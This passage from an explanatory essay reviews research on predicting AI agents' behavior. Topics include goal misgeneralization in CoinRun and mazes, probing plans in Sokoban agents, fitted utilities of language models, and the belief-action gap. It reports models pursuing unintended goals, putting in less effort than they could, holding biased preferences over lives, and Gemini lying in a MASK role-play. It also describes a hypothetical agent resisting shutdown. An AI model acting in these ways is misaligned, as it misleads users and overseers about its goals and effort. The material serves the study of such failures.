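| AutoToM | 20% | 16% |

Random guessing among the six actions would be right 17 percent of the time. ROTE also beat behavior cloning for both kinds of agent. To test the methods in new settings, the researchers gave each method 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior, then moved the agent to a different grid. ROTE used the same programs and weights as before. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still clearly more accurate than the alternatives.

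ROTE, which uses behavioral rules, predicted better than AutoToM, which explicitly infers goals, but the comparison favored ROTE. The agents were scripts, not agents trained by reinforcement learning, and even the human players were acting out their own interpretations of the same ten scripts. AutoToM's score is also a poor measure of how much goals can contribute to prediction. With two of the three language models it got no predictions right, which is worse than random guessing, so the system probably failed to produce usable answers.

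People's predictions are a better comparison. Jha and colleagues asked 25 people to predict the same kinds of agents and found no statistically significant difference between their overall accuracy and ROTE's. When the agents were human players, ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive routines, such as moving in an L shape. People were better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but also a repetitive clockwise patrol. They may have done better partly because they had seen three additional episodes of each agent.

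In a household simulator where the agents were language models, ROTE again beat the other methods. But its accuracy fell when the researchers required every program to be a fixed set of states with rules for switching between them. They suggest inverse planning may suit such settings better.

Inverse planning with language models can also work well when someone supplies suitable hypotheses. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each action would be under 20 possible food preferences, and did the Bayesian calculation separately (*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*). In their text-based task, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant toward a Japanese one, finds it closed, and returns to eat Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. This suggests that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese,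 then Mexican.

The combined method gave this ranking a probability of 48 percent. When GPT-4o did all the reasoning from a single prompt, it gave 12 percent. Three other ways of using the model gave less than 4 percent, below the 5 percent each hypothesis started with. Two of them raised the probability that the person simply preferred Chinese food, which the person chose in the end. But the right answer was among the hypotheses from the start, and the task was to infer a preference rather than predict the person's next action.

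### The coin at the end of the level

In all of these contests, the agents did what their designers had scripted or trained them to do. Forecasting is harder when an agent has learned something other than what its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts competently but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.

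The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorize them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

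"It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predict the same behavior in every training level, so observing more of those levels can't distinguish between them. Replacing the goals with a behavioral summary doesn't solve the problem. An observer could record that the agent reaches the coin, or that it reaches the right-hand end, in nearly every training level. Both summaries are accurate, but they predict different behavior once the coin is moved.

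Suppose a forecaster considers the two goals equally likely before the coin moves. Assume that an agent that wants the coin will collect it with probability 0.9, and that one that wants to go right will collect it by accident with probability 0.1. The forecast is 0.5, the same as for someone who knows nothing about the agent. If the agent misses the coin in the first changed level, the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of "go right", and the forecast that it will collect the next coin drops to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. The forecaster therefore learns more about the agent's goal from one changed level than from all the training levels.

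Langosco and colleagues designed the levels so that the two goals could lead to different behavior, but only the test showed which one the agent had learned. They do offer a reason to expect "go right", suggesting that training tends to favor goals that are simpler to detect or that give more frequent guidance than the intended one. A forecaster who accepted this before the test could have judged "go right" more likely than not.

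Even "go right" isn't a complete description of the agent. The researchers measured how often their agents ran into an invisible coin, to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would touch it by accident. The trained agent touched the real coin somewhat more often than that.

### Actor and critic

"Go to the wall at the end" describes the agent's behavior on the ordinary levels just as well as "go right" does. Langosco and colleagues tested the two descriptions by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

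The result is striking because the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, assigned high value to the wall. A separate component, the actor, chooses the actions. When the researchers checked the critic on 950 images from the game, it gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through it.

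The simple behavioral rule "keep moving right" correctly predicted what the agent did all 114 times. Anyone who took the critic's values as a direct reading of what the agent wants would have expected it to stop at the wall or return to it, and would have been wrong every time. The critic's values influence the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use them when it chooses an action, so the two can generalize differently.

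### Other goals that came apart

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in mazes. They trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The description "it wants to reach the upper right corner" predicts the mouse's route in any maze. A simple rule such as "move up and right" would be much less accurate, because each maze is new and the way to the corner often leads left or down first. But an observer who assumed that the mouse wanted cheese would have predicted the wrong destination.

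In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random location. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the training records were no basis for predicting whether the agent would choose by color or by shape. The table shows how three forecasters would have scored on average.

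| Forecast | Probability of the gem | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants yellow things | 0.89 | 0.50 bits |
| No opinion | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| The agent wants lines | 0.11 | 2.85 bits |

Choosing the right goal would have reduced the forecaster's loss by half a bit per trial, while choosing the wrong one would have increased it by nearly two bits. A forecaster with no evidence about which goal is right does better to split the probability between them than to pick one.

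In the third environment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. "It wants keys" explains most of this behavior, but a rule such as "head for anything that looks like a key" also explains why it tried to reach the icons.

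Langosco and colleagues also applied the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices to a small grid world, where the possible goals were all the squares an agent could reach. They generated four kinds of behavior and computed each model family's total log loss in nats.

| Behavior | Agent models | Device models |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
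| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

For the behavior that misses the moved goal, the agent models predict better than the device models by 15.9 nats, or odds of about 8 million to 1. They aren't given the goal in advance. The calculation starts with every square as a possible goal and includes a penalty for having to find the right one, but it infers the goal from the same test paths it scores. Assuming a goal also improves prediction only while the system stays competent. When the system gets stuck, the device models predict its behavior slightly better.

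### How varied training changes the forecast

Small changes in training can greatly reduce goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, moving the coin to a random place in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and a higher percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them wherever they were.

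In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and made the region larger for each successive agent. Performance improved as the region grew, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the exact corner no longer always led to the cheese.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent called ACE kept training in the levels with moved coins. It received no information about rewards there, but learned to go for the coin.

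Knowing how varied an agent's training was can therefore improve a forecast even if the observer has never watched the agent in a changed environment. An observer who has watched it on the varied training levels learns even more, because the 2 percent of levels with moved coins help the agent learn the intended goal and also let the observer see whether it has. But these experiments don't establish how much variety is enough in general. Variation over a fifth of the level was enough in one game, but variation over a small region around the corner was not enough in another.

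### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An observer with access to an agent's network may be able to find out where the agent is going before it gets there. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers had given it neither a model of the game nor a planning algorithm. It was unclear whether the agent chose its actions based on their expected results or had only learned a large collection of habits.

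The agent's network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

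As the network ran, the agent seemed to extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and it sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later behavior more accurately.

A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed the agent's behavior. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route,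 and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans, so the assumption behind the intentional description is roughly right for this agent. Bush and colleagues also give examples of sensible plans in levels unlike any in training, including some with extra boxes and some in which walls appear or disappear.

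However, the probes show the agent's planned route on a particular board, not its goal. They don't show what it would do if the targets looked different or if it had another way to earn reward. If a similar probe worked on the CoinRun agent, an observer could put the agent in a level with a moved coin and see, before it took a step, that it was going to head for the wall. But the observer would first need that level, and could then learn the same thing by watching the agent play it.

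### Internal plans and simulated futures

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger measured how much knowing an agent's plans improves forecasts of its actions. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. The third used the type of network that Bush and colleagues later examined, and the fourth, IMPALA, shows no sign of planning. Another network then predicted each agent's next five actions in new levels, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

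After training on 50,000 recorded moves, the predictor correctly predicted MuZero's behavior 40 percent of the time when it saw only the current board and action. This is the accuracy that a policy description learned from behavior could achieve. When the predictor also saw the line of play that MuZero had explored most, its accuracy rose to 87 percent. Seeing Thinker's plans improved accuracy by a similar amount. For the two agents without explicit planning, seeing their internal activity improved accuracy only moderately.

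For those two agents, Chung and colleagues also tried simulation, running the agent's own policy for five steps in a learned model of the game and giving the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. Simulation requires knowing what situations the agent will meet, and the learned model could predict these almost perfectly because Sokoban is fully visible and has simple rules.

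The researchers then made it harder to model the game accurately in three separate ways. They used a much smaller model, canceled a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displayed the agent's position slightly wrong. Predictions from plans generally lost less accuracy than predictions from simulation. A poor model can produce boards that the agent never saw in training, where it may act in ways it wouldn't in the real game. A plan can remain useful even if it gets some details of the future wrong. But the plans and the simulations came from different agents, which may explain part of the difference.

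Chung and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent would step on a particular blue square within the next five moves. The square had no effect on the reward. Simulation in an accurate model predicted this very well. Explicit plans also helped, though less. The internal activity of the agents without explicit planning didn't help, probably because their networks had learned to ignore the square. An agent's internal activity may therefore contain little information about behavior that matters to an observer but doesn't affect the agent's reward, such as whether a robot will walk across a flower bed.

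## Goals and beliefs ascribed to language model agents

The maze and Sokoban agents each learned one task from a reward, and an observer had to work out what they had learned. A language model agent usually gets its goal from its prompt, so the observer knows the intended goal. But the agent's behavior also depends on what the model learned from its training text, so the stated goal may predict only part of what it does.

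### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square in a maze drawn in text characters, one move at a time. The model could see the whole maze, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything. The mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and their interiors ranged from open floor to dense walls. The researchers counted how many of the model's moves lay on a shortest path.

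On average, 97 percent of the agent's moves were correct in the smallest mazes and 79 percent in the largest. The average was 100 percent in mazes without walls and 67 percent in those with the densest walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A policy summary such as "it mostly goes right" would therefore have failed when the maze was rotated, while "it wants to reach the goal square and plans fairly well" would still have predicted the agent's behavior, as long as the forecaster expected more mistakes in harder mazes.

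### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested a model in mazes where it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door but left the key in place, the model still fetched the key in 17 percent of runs. About 97 percent of all moves were optimal, but 75 percent of the non-optimal ones went toward the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs when the key was present, compared with 76 percent when it was absent.

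The stated goal implies that the model will pass up a key that takes it out of its way. Suppose a forecaster trusted this and put the probability of the model fetching the key at 0.02. In the maze without a door, that forecast would have lost 0.98 bits per run, only slightly less than the 1 bit lost by forecasting 0.5. A forecaster who assumed that the model wants keys and forecast 0.9 would have lost 2.78 bits. A policy summary drawn from the mazes with doors, where the model always fetched the key, leads to the same bad forecast. The best constant forecast, 0.17, loses 0.66 bits, but nobody could have known that number beforehand.

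Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. This could be a habit, in which the word "key" makes moves toward the key more likely. Alternatively, the model may be writing the moves of someone playing an adventure game, who would tend to pick up whatever is lying around, especially when it takes no extra effort. The higher rate on the route where the key added no steps fits this second explanation. It also fits a weak desire for keys alongside the main goal, or a sensible guess about the puzzle, because the prompt explained what keys and doors were and a reader might take that as a hint.

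All of these explanations correctly predict the direction of the error, but not its size. They predict different results if someone rewrites the prompt. If the habit depends on the word "key", calling the key "a blue tile" should end the detours in any setting. If the model is playing a gamer, describing the maze as a warehouse floor should reduce the detours even if the word "key" stays in the prompt.

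### Failure from inability and failure from lack of effort

When the model goes wrong in a dense maze, it may be unable to find the way, or it may not be trying to. The distinction matters for forecasting. Suppose the refund agent keeps accepting forged receipts. A better image reader will help if the agent can't recognize forgeries, but not if it recognizes them when asked and doesn't check for them while working through a queue of claims.

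Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't make this distinction, because an agent that fails often gets a low score whatever the reason. The score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does, and its exact formula is:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Everitt and colleagues estimate how well a model would perform if it made full use of its abilities. They test each ability separately and then simulate an agent that uses all of them. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent, so measuring a block several times gives a better estimate of its height. Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 centimeters on average. Suppose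 the model would average 17 centimeters if it measured as carefully as it could, but actually averages 16.5. Its score is the actual improvement over random choice divided by the possible improvement, which is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when it was building something than when its only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed below its abilities. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date. A more lasting result is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that a score from one task can help predict effort on another, though all the tasks involved stacking or measuring blocks.

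The measure depends on the assumption that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one that contains it. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that skimps on measurements may therefore be pursuing another goal competently, and a forecaster who attributed its behavior to laziness would wrongly expect it to put little effort into being brief.

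### The maze inside the network

Arghal and colleagues looked inside the network for the cause of the maze errors. They trained probes to identify what was on each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but recovered the walls poorly, so the network seems to represent the maze only roughly.

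If the model acts on a blurred map of the maze, some of its wrong moves should be right according to that map. Averaged over maze sizes, 58 percent of the wrong moves were right according to the decoded map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four directions and often more than one is good. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the real maze did, with 82.5 percent of moves optimal on the map and about 87 percent optimal in the real maze. The map did better than the real maze when several possible positions of the model and the goal were allowed, but that is an easier standard to meet. For someone who can already see the maze, the decoded beliefs mainly help to explain errors after the fact.

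The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time from activity recorded before the model wrote any reasoning, and 66.5 percent from activity recorded afterward. For longer sequences, the earlier activity was more useful, but the absolute difference was small. The decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The Sokoban agent's plans were much easier to decode, and changing them usually changed its route. In GPT-OSS-20B, editing the internal activity affected the next move only when the researchers edited all layers at once, so it is uncertain whether the model uses the map and plans that the probes found.

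### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

In a maze, someone has told the model what to aim for. To find out what a model prefers when nobody has told it, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. There were 500 outcomes in all, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation to allow for inconsistent answers. If outcome x has mean utility μ_x and variance σ_x², the model chooses x over y with probability

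Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5 each, for example, the probability is Φ(0.6), or 0.73.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Some fitted preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's preferences implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

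*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model forced to answer with a single token automatically follows a standard economic model of choice. The network gives each possible answer a score z and picks answer A with probability exp(z_A) / Σ exp(z), which is the formula economists use with utilities in place of z. Utilities can therefore describe any single choice, just as any policy fits a reward equal to the logarithm of its own probabilities. The description is informative only if the same utilities hold when the options or the wording change. In the paper's experiments, the models' preferences seldom formed cycles and the models handled risk and return sensibly, but the paper treats this coherence as a separate property from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features.

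Critics have concentrated on wording. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions on social and political attitudes. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues had guarded against order effects by asking every question in both orders and pooling the results, so that a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent. But they did not let models answer that they were indifferent, and when Khan and colleagues added that option in a case study, the main findings did not replicate. A forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference, so a forecaster who takes the exchange rate for lives at face value may overestimate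 its effect on a model's behavior.

Another approach starts from a theory of what the speaker is weighing up. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used a model that psychologists had developed for polite speech. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it was. The speaker chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not terrible", according to

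U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre.

The three terms represent telling the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker, and the weights ω set how much each one counts. The fitted weights moved in sensible directions. Models with a small reasoning budget gave more weight to appearing informative than models with none, and instructions to be kind or informative changed the weights more than they do in people. On held-out answers, predictions from the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Random weights are a weak baseline, and the held-out answers came from the same kind of story about cakes and poems as the answers used for fitting.

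### Whether fitted utilities predict a new kind of behavior

Mazeika and colleagues took a first step beyond forced choices by asking open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum a model would save from a fire. They checked whether the model's answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that option in more than 60 percent of cases. This is well above chance when there are many options, but naming an option in a sentence is still similar to choosing it by letter.

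In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in the same way, which predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three other language models, which could not see the outcomes, judged which text was better.

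To check that the quality of the writing could change at all, Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the text from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
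| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

(The third row gives the essay version of the wording but the average for all four tasks.)

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. A forecaster who treated the fitted utilities as motives and gave the preferred outcome a 0.75 chance of producing the better text would have lost 1.19 bits per comparison, compared with 1 bit for a forecaster who assigned even odds. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing the essays helped. Urging the models improved the texts, so they were not already doing their best. They may have doubted that a sponsor would pay for anything, but harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the writing worse. Training against harmful requests could explain that effect without the models weighing consequences.

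Zhou and Ackerman cite a related study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Together, the results suggest that fitted utilities carry over to other situations in which a model says what it favors, but not to how hard it works. Two simpler descriptions did predict writing quality, namely that the model wants to do what its prompt asks and that it writes as the character it has been told to be. A model told to be a world-class essayist writes better than one told to be a skilled essayist. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of 2026, so stronger models may behave differently.

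### The gap between beliefs and moves

An intentional forecast needs both beliefs and goals, and it assumes that they lead to action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They again used GPT-OSS-20B and recorded 3,194 decisions from 200 runs in a single 9-by-9 maze with a key and a locked door.

They estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. Probes on its internal activity gave a probability for each position it might think it was in, and for whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the square to its left was a wall. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a value g to each situation, so that the model would tend to move toward situations with higher values. The belief-action gap for a move a is

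R = max over a′ of E[g(result of a′)] − E[g(result of a)],

with the averages taken over the decoded beliefs. Suppose the probes give a 70 percent chance that the model thinks it is in a corridor, where going up is worth 2 and going right is worth 0. They give a 30 percent chance that it thinks it is in a side room, where going up is worth 0 and going right is worth 1. Going up is then worth 1.4 on average and going right 0.3. If the model goes right, the gap is 1.1.

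| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief-action gap where every probe was correct | 0.514 | 0.288 |
| Probability of correctly decoding possession of the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probability of decoding the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |

(The last two rows are for situations the probes had not seen in training.)

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to work by giving the model a more precise idea of where it is. The mismatch between moves and beliefs also remains when the decoded beliefs are accurate, so false beliefs can't explain most of the bad moves.

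These numbers depend on the fitted values, which predicted only 45.2 percent of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2 percent before it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Part of the gap may reflect a poor account of the model's goals. In a similar maze with four rooms, the same method predicted shortest-path moves with 96 percent accuracy when the researchers trained it on them, but only 45.4 percent of the model's own moves. The network's activity contained the information needed to find the goal, but the model's behavior followed that information only loosely.

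In three decisions, the model moved into a wall, although it answered correctly when asked whether that direction was blocked. Anyone who predicted these moves from the model's goal and stated beliefs would have been confident but wrong. This is clear without any fitted values. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is, and Okcu and colleagues warn that asking the model a question may bring out information that it didn't use when it moved.

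The written reasoning predicted the model's actions better. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made the model choose a move immediately. The probability the model gave to the move it eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and its favorite move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its favorite move coincided with a change in whether one of its reported beliefs was correct.

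Editing the text also changed the model's choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying the model's second choice was right, it switched every time if its confidence in the eventual move had been below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases if it had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Targeted edits to the model's internal activity produced the intended move no more often than random edits did. An observer who can read half of the reasoning and run the model from there can thus forecast its move well, but this is closer to watching the policy than to reasoning from beliefs and goals.

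### Beliefs that change with the prompt

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, starts from the observation that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions lets an observer make a good guess at the third. An animal's desires are mostly known, since it wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, so an observer who sees a dog creep toward an unattended plate can infer what it believes about the food. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are in doubt, and a model that only converses takes no actions apart from what it writes. People give away a lie by acting against what they have said, but when such a model contradicts itself, the observer has only two statements, and nothing shows which one is its real belief.

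Changing the context is the obvious way to test a model's belief, but it may also change the belief or lead the model to play a role. Smith and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, they told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen until it was given strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself.

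The other example comes from MASK, a test of honesty. The instructions tell the model to play a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also narrated the scene like a novelist, describing its own stiff posture and adrenaline. When asked directly, most of the models tested rated such instructions as much less likely to occur in real use than instructions taken from real applications. When told to stop role-playing and talk about itself, Gemini almost always stopped playing the agent. MASK's scoring rules count the false answer as a lie by the model. But Gemini may only have been writing fiction, and on the simulator account, which treats a language model as a generator of many characters, the lie belongs to the fictional secret service agent.

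Interpretationists reply that a belief doesn't have to last or have a matching structure inside the network. They follow Dennett in holding that a system has a belief if assuming so predicts what it does, a view Smith and colleagues share despite their doubts about particular cases. "It believes it is Qwen" predicts Gemini's answers while the instruction stands, so the description is correct for that conversation. Programmers make such predictions every day. For example, a programmer sees that a model is confused because it "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, adds a line to the prompt, and expects the confusion to end. This prediction works because context changes the model's beliefs so easily.

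People's beliefs are also somewhat vague. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who gets to the office and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. The description "they think it's at home" still predicts where they will look.

The reply preserves belief ascription within a single context, but it requires a longer description that lists which beliefs go with which prompts. It doesn't help a forecaster who has measured a belief in one context and needs to apply it in another. If Gemini lies to the president in a spy story, the forecaster can't infer whether the refund agent will lie to a customer without a reason to think that the model treats both situations the same way. The forecaster can get some evidence of this beforehand by asking the agent to drop the role. That request worked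 almost every time on the spy stories and rarely on the claim to be Qwen, so it can help show whether the refund agent is treating its job as a story.

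## What the simulator and persona accounts claim, and the evidence from inside models

According to the simulator account, everything a language model writes is a line for some character, like Gemini's lie to the president. The model has no single character or goal of its own, so a forecaster has to work out which character the preceding text makes likely.

### How a network learns to write as different people

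Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why predicting text might teach a network to do this. Language models learn from documents by people who disagree with one another, so the collection expresses no consistent set of beliefs. But each document usually has one author, whose beliefs are mostly consistent. Someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual views, and a model that infers those views can better predict the rest of the document.

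Andreas used a toy encyclopedia to show that a network can write consistently as someone whose beliefs the network as a whole does not hold. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, unlabeled by author. When the network wrote its own articles, 31 percent were consistent with the first kind of author, 33 percent with the second, and 36 percent only with the third. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal activity with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's statements 89 percent of the time.

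Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit came to track whether a review was favorable, and it classified film reviews as favorable or unfavorable with 92 percent accuracy. Holding the unit at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews.

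### Simulators and the characters they produce

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) compares a language model to the laws of physics and its characters to things that obey those laws. A wrong answer from the model may be the character's mistake, just as a wrong answer on a test is the student's mistake and not a failure of physics. A different prompt may produce a character who knows the right answer.

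This view conflicts with an intentional description of the network itself. If the network were an agent that wanted to predict text correctly, one would expect it to make its future inputs easier to predict, improve itself, and resist being switched off. *Simulators* argues that pre-training gives no reason to expect any of this. Pre-training scores the network's predictions one at a time against text that already exists, so it never rewards the network for changing what comes next.

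A forecaster can write the simulator account as an average over characters c:

P(next text | context) = Σ P(c | context) × P(next text | c, context).

This is the same calculation that an observer uses in inverse planning, with characters in place of goals. Suppose the refund agent runs on a network without post-training, and the conversation so far suggests that the network is writing a careful clerk with probability 0.9 and a pushover with probability 0.1. The clerk would pay a large claim with probability 0.2 and the pushover with probability 0.9, so the forecast probability of payment is 0.27. The customer then asks the agent to write its next message as a limerick, which has nothing to do with refunds, and the agent agrees. If a pushover is eight times as likely as a clerk to agree, the odds in favor of the clerk fall from 9:1 to 9:8, and the forecast probability of payment rises to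 0.53.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that a model needn't settle on one character. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, asks some questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Anyone who believed the model had an object in mind would have predicted the same answer every time. That prediction would be right for a model that first wrote the object down in hidden reasoning.

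Generating answers repeatedly can also help a forecaster distinguish kinds of false statement. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a model that is making things up will give a different answer each time. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep answering that France are the champions, as an honest person in 2018 would have. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent with any one customer, but it will lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A forecaster can detect this by posing as both buyers.

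Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models without post-training, and they said it was unclear how far the distinction between simulator and character would still apply after post-training. The account also gives forecasters little guidance in situations unlike any in the training text. *Simulators* acknowledges that many different rules could fit that text equally well and still give different predictions for such situations.

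### The persona selection model

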